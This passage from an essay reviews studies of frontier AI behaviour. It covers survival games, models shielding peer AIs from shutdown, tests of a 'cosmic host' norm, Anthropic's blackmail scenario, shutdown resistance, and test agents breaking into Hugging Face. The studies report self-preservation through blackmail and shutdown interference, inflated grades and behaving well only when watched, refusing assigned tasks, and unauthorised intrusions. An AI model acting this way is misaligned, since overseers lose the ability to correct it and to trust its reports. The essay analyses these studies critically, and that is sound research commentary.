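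Another of Masumori and Ikegami's tests casts doubt on their view that the attacks are evidence of genuine survival instincts. They told each model to fetch treasure from across an area of lethal poison. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku obeyed in only a third of trials, although both always obeyed when the path was safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro always walked into the poison. A single survival instinct can't easily explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro would kill a neighbour for energy but walk into poison for treasure, or why Claude 3.5 Haiku would give its energy away but usually refuse to cross the poison.

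The results also don't support their claim that larger models are more aggressive, since GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-creature test. The clearest finding is that models given the same scarce resources behaved very differently, from killing a neighbour to feeding it. If advanced AIs vary as much, a weaker civilisation's fate could depend on which developer's AI it met.

### AI systems protecting other AI systems

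Models sometimes protect others without being asked. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models routine office tasks, such as marking another AI's work. If a model did its task properly, the company would shut the other AI down. The model also learned about its past dealings with the other AI, but nobody told it to protect that AI.

All eight models sometimes protected the other AI anyway. They gave it better marks than it deserved, interfered with its shutdown, or moved its files to safety. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown of an AI that had worked well with it. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to protect the other AI openly, by refusing to do the task, calling the shutdown unethical, and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal.

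The models also protected AIs that had been uncooperative, but less often. This resembles how people treat allies, and it would be bad for a weaker civilisation that had never helped its powerful neighbour. Some models also protected themselves more when they had information about another AI. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with that information, compared with 1 per cent without it.

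A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, tested five of the same models. It confirmed that they protected other AIs, and mostly confirmed that they protected cooperative ones more. Its rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter and colleagues reran their own tests on Gemini 3 Flash, they also got different results, perhaps because Google had changed the model.

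In the replication, the researchers also tested four models with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, in place of the AI that faced shutdown. They found no significant difference in how often the models protected the human and the AI. This counts against the idea that AIs are loyal to their own kind. The models may have learned to avoid harming anyone they work with, and treated shutdown as harm.

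That would be mildly encouraging for humans, but losing a job is much less serious than dying, and helping a colleague put the models in no danger. We can't tell from the results whether a model would risk its own existence for a person. A protective model also isn't necessarily safe, because each of these models overrode the wishes of the people it worked for. Most people would want an AI to refuse an order to kill somebody, but not to falsify its reports whenever it thought a shutdown was unfair.

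It is unclear whether more capable models will be more protective. In the replication, protection generally became less common as Qwen3.5 models got larger, though not at every step. More time to reason made Gemini 3 Flash more protective, but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so.

Training may change how a model protects another AI more than how often it does so. The replication followed a small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The model's total score for protective misbehaviour hardly changed across the stages (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1). But by the last stage it was less likely to move the other AI's files, and more likely to behave well only when it thought somebody was watching. The replication followed only this one model through training, so the pattern may not hold for others.

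### Asking models about cosmic norms

The tests so far concern a model's own survival or that of somebody it works with. A 2026 project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, instead tested whether models would follow the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. Language models wrote its 30 fictional scenarios, drawing on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myths. In each scenario, the model being tested had to choose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering, and acting as the cosmic host would want.

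The models included versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-5, Qwen 3, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3.1. They answered first without special instructions, and then after reading a constitution of principles for a superintelligence. Six delegates, each representing a moral outlook, had shaped this constitution by proposing changes to a draft based on Anthropic's published principles. One version of the constitution put the probability that a cosmic host exists at 90 per cent.

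Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro ranked the host's norms first in 18 per cent of its answers. With the 90 per cent constitution, this rose to 35 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6's share rose only from 7 to 10 per cent, and GPT-5.1's fell slightly. Most models usually ranked the host's norms last.

Most of these tests used only three runs per scenario, giving 90 answers, so Gemini 3 Pro's 17-point change is about 15 answers and Claude Opus 4.6's 3-point change is about three. Even if the 90 answers were independent, the margin of error on Gemini 3 Pro's change would be roughly 13 points either way, and three answers to the same scenario are not independent. The constitution probably changed Gemini 3 Pro's answers, but its effect on Claude Opus 4.6 could easily be zero.

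The project also tested a constitution that left out aliens, simulations and the host, and kept only the idea of choosing rules that similar agents everywhere could follow. It moved Gemini 3 Pro by 25 points, more than the full version did, so the model was not just reacting to mentions of aliens. However, the shorter version also left out a rule that put preventing severe suffering above everything else, which may be why more answers favoured the host.

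That rule could matter a lot in one scenario, where the host apparently preferred to keep a machine running although trillions of simulated beings inside it were suffering. Several models that sided with the host when given no constitution stopped siding with it after reading the constitution that described the host. A version of Qwen 3 that reasoned before answering argued that tolerating torture would undermine cooperation, because civilisations couldn't trust a partner that accepted it. Siding with the host can therefore mean failing to protect the weak, and a model that favours cosmic norms isn't necessarily more likely to spare anyone.

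The models answered multiple-choice questions about stories and lost nothing by choosing generously. Their answers are much stronger evidence of what models say about advanced agents than of what an advanced agent would do.

### How far to trust the AI tests

Models in these tests may be playing a role. In Anthropic's scenario, a fictional assistant found a shutdown plan and a guilty secret in a handful of emails, a setup that resembles a thriller plot and hints at what should happen next. Anthropic admits that placing these facts so close together may have encouraged the models to use them. It also repeatedly changed the scenario until two Claude models misbehaved more often. The resulting rates show what models can be led to do, but they don't measure how often models would do it in ordinary work, where they could usually find a harmless alternative. When Anthropic published the results,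 it knew of no such misbehaviour outside a test.

An AI that controlled real weapons and was only acting out the story of a threatened machine would kill just as many people as one that truly feared death. Its behaviour would be much less predictable, though, because it might play a different role in a different story.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive more often when it stated that its situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. This is evidence against the view that models misbehave only because they recognise a test. Anthropic ran the scenario 500 times, asking the model to decide before acting whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the 107 runs it called real and 6.5 per cent of the 324 it called a test, and reached no decision in the rest.

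These figures suggest that artificial tests could make a model look safer than it is. They don't prove it, because Anthropic didn't choose which runs the model would call real, and something else about a run might have made the model more likely both to blackmail and to call the situation real. A model's stated beliefs may also differ from what determines its behaviour.

Small changes in an instruction can affect a model's behaviour as much as the threat itself does. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, even when told not to. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey it when it was in their standing instructions than when it was in the user's message.

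Kahn describes a Google DeepMind study from March 2026 that traced much of the earlier blackmail and scheming to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. The behaviour almost disappeared without such language. This finding fits GPT-4.1, which stopped blackmailing when Anthropic gave it no goal, but not Claude Opus 4, which mostly continued. The finding also doesn't explain why models protected other AIs, because Dawn Song, who led the research on that behaviour, says her team's prompts never stressed the task's importance.

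Song's team doesn't know why the models protected one another. The possible explanations it gives include role-play, imitation of the training data, an overly broad idea of harm and a real motive to preserve others. These would have very different consequences in a far more capable AI. For example, different training might remove imitation but leave a real motive in place.

Evidence also came from outside a fictional office in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* notes that the agents had set up their own message board and taken unauthorised actions to help one another. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face had not threatened the agents and had no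 part in the test, but they did real damage to it, apparently because it had something they wanted.
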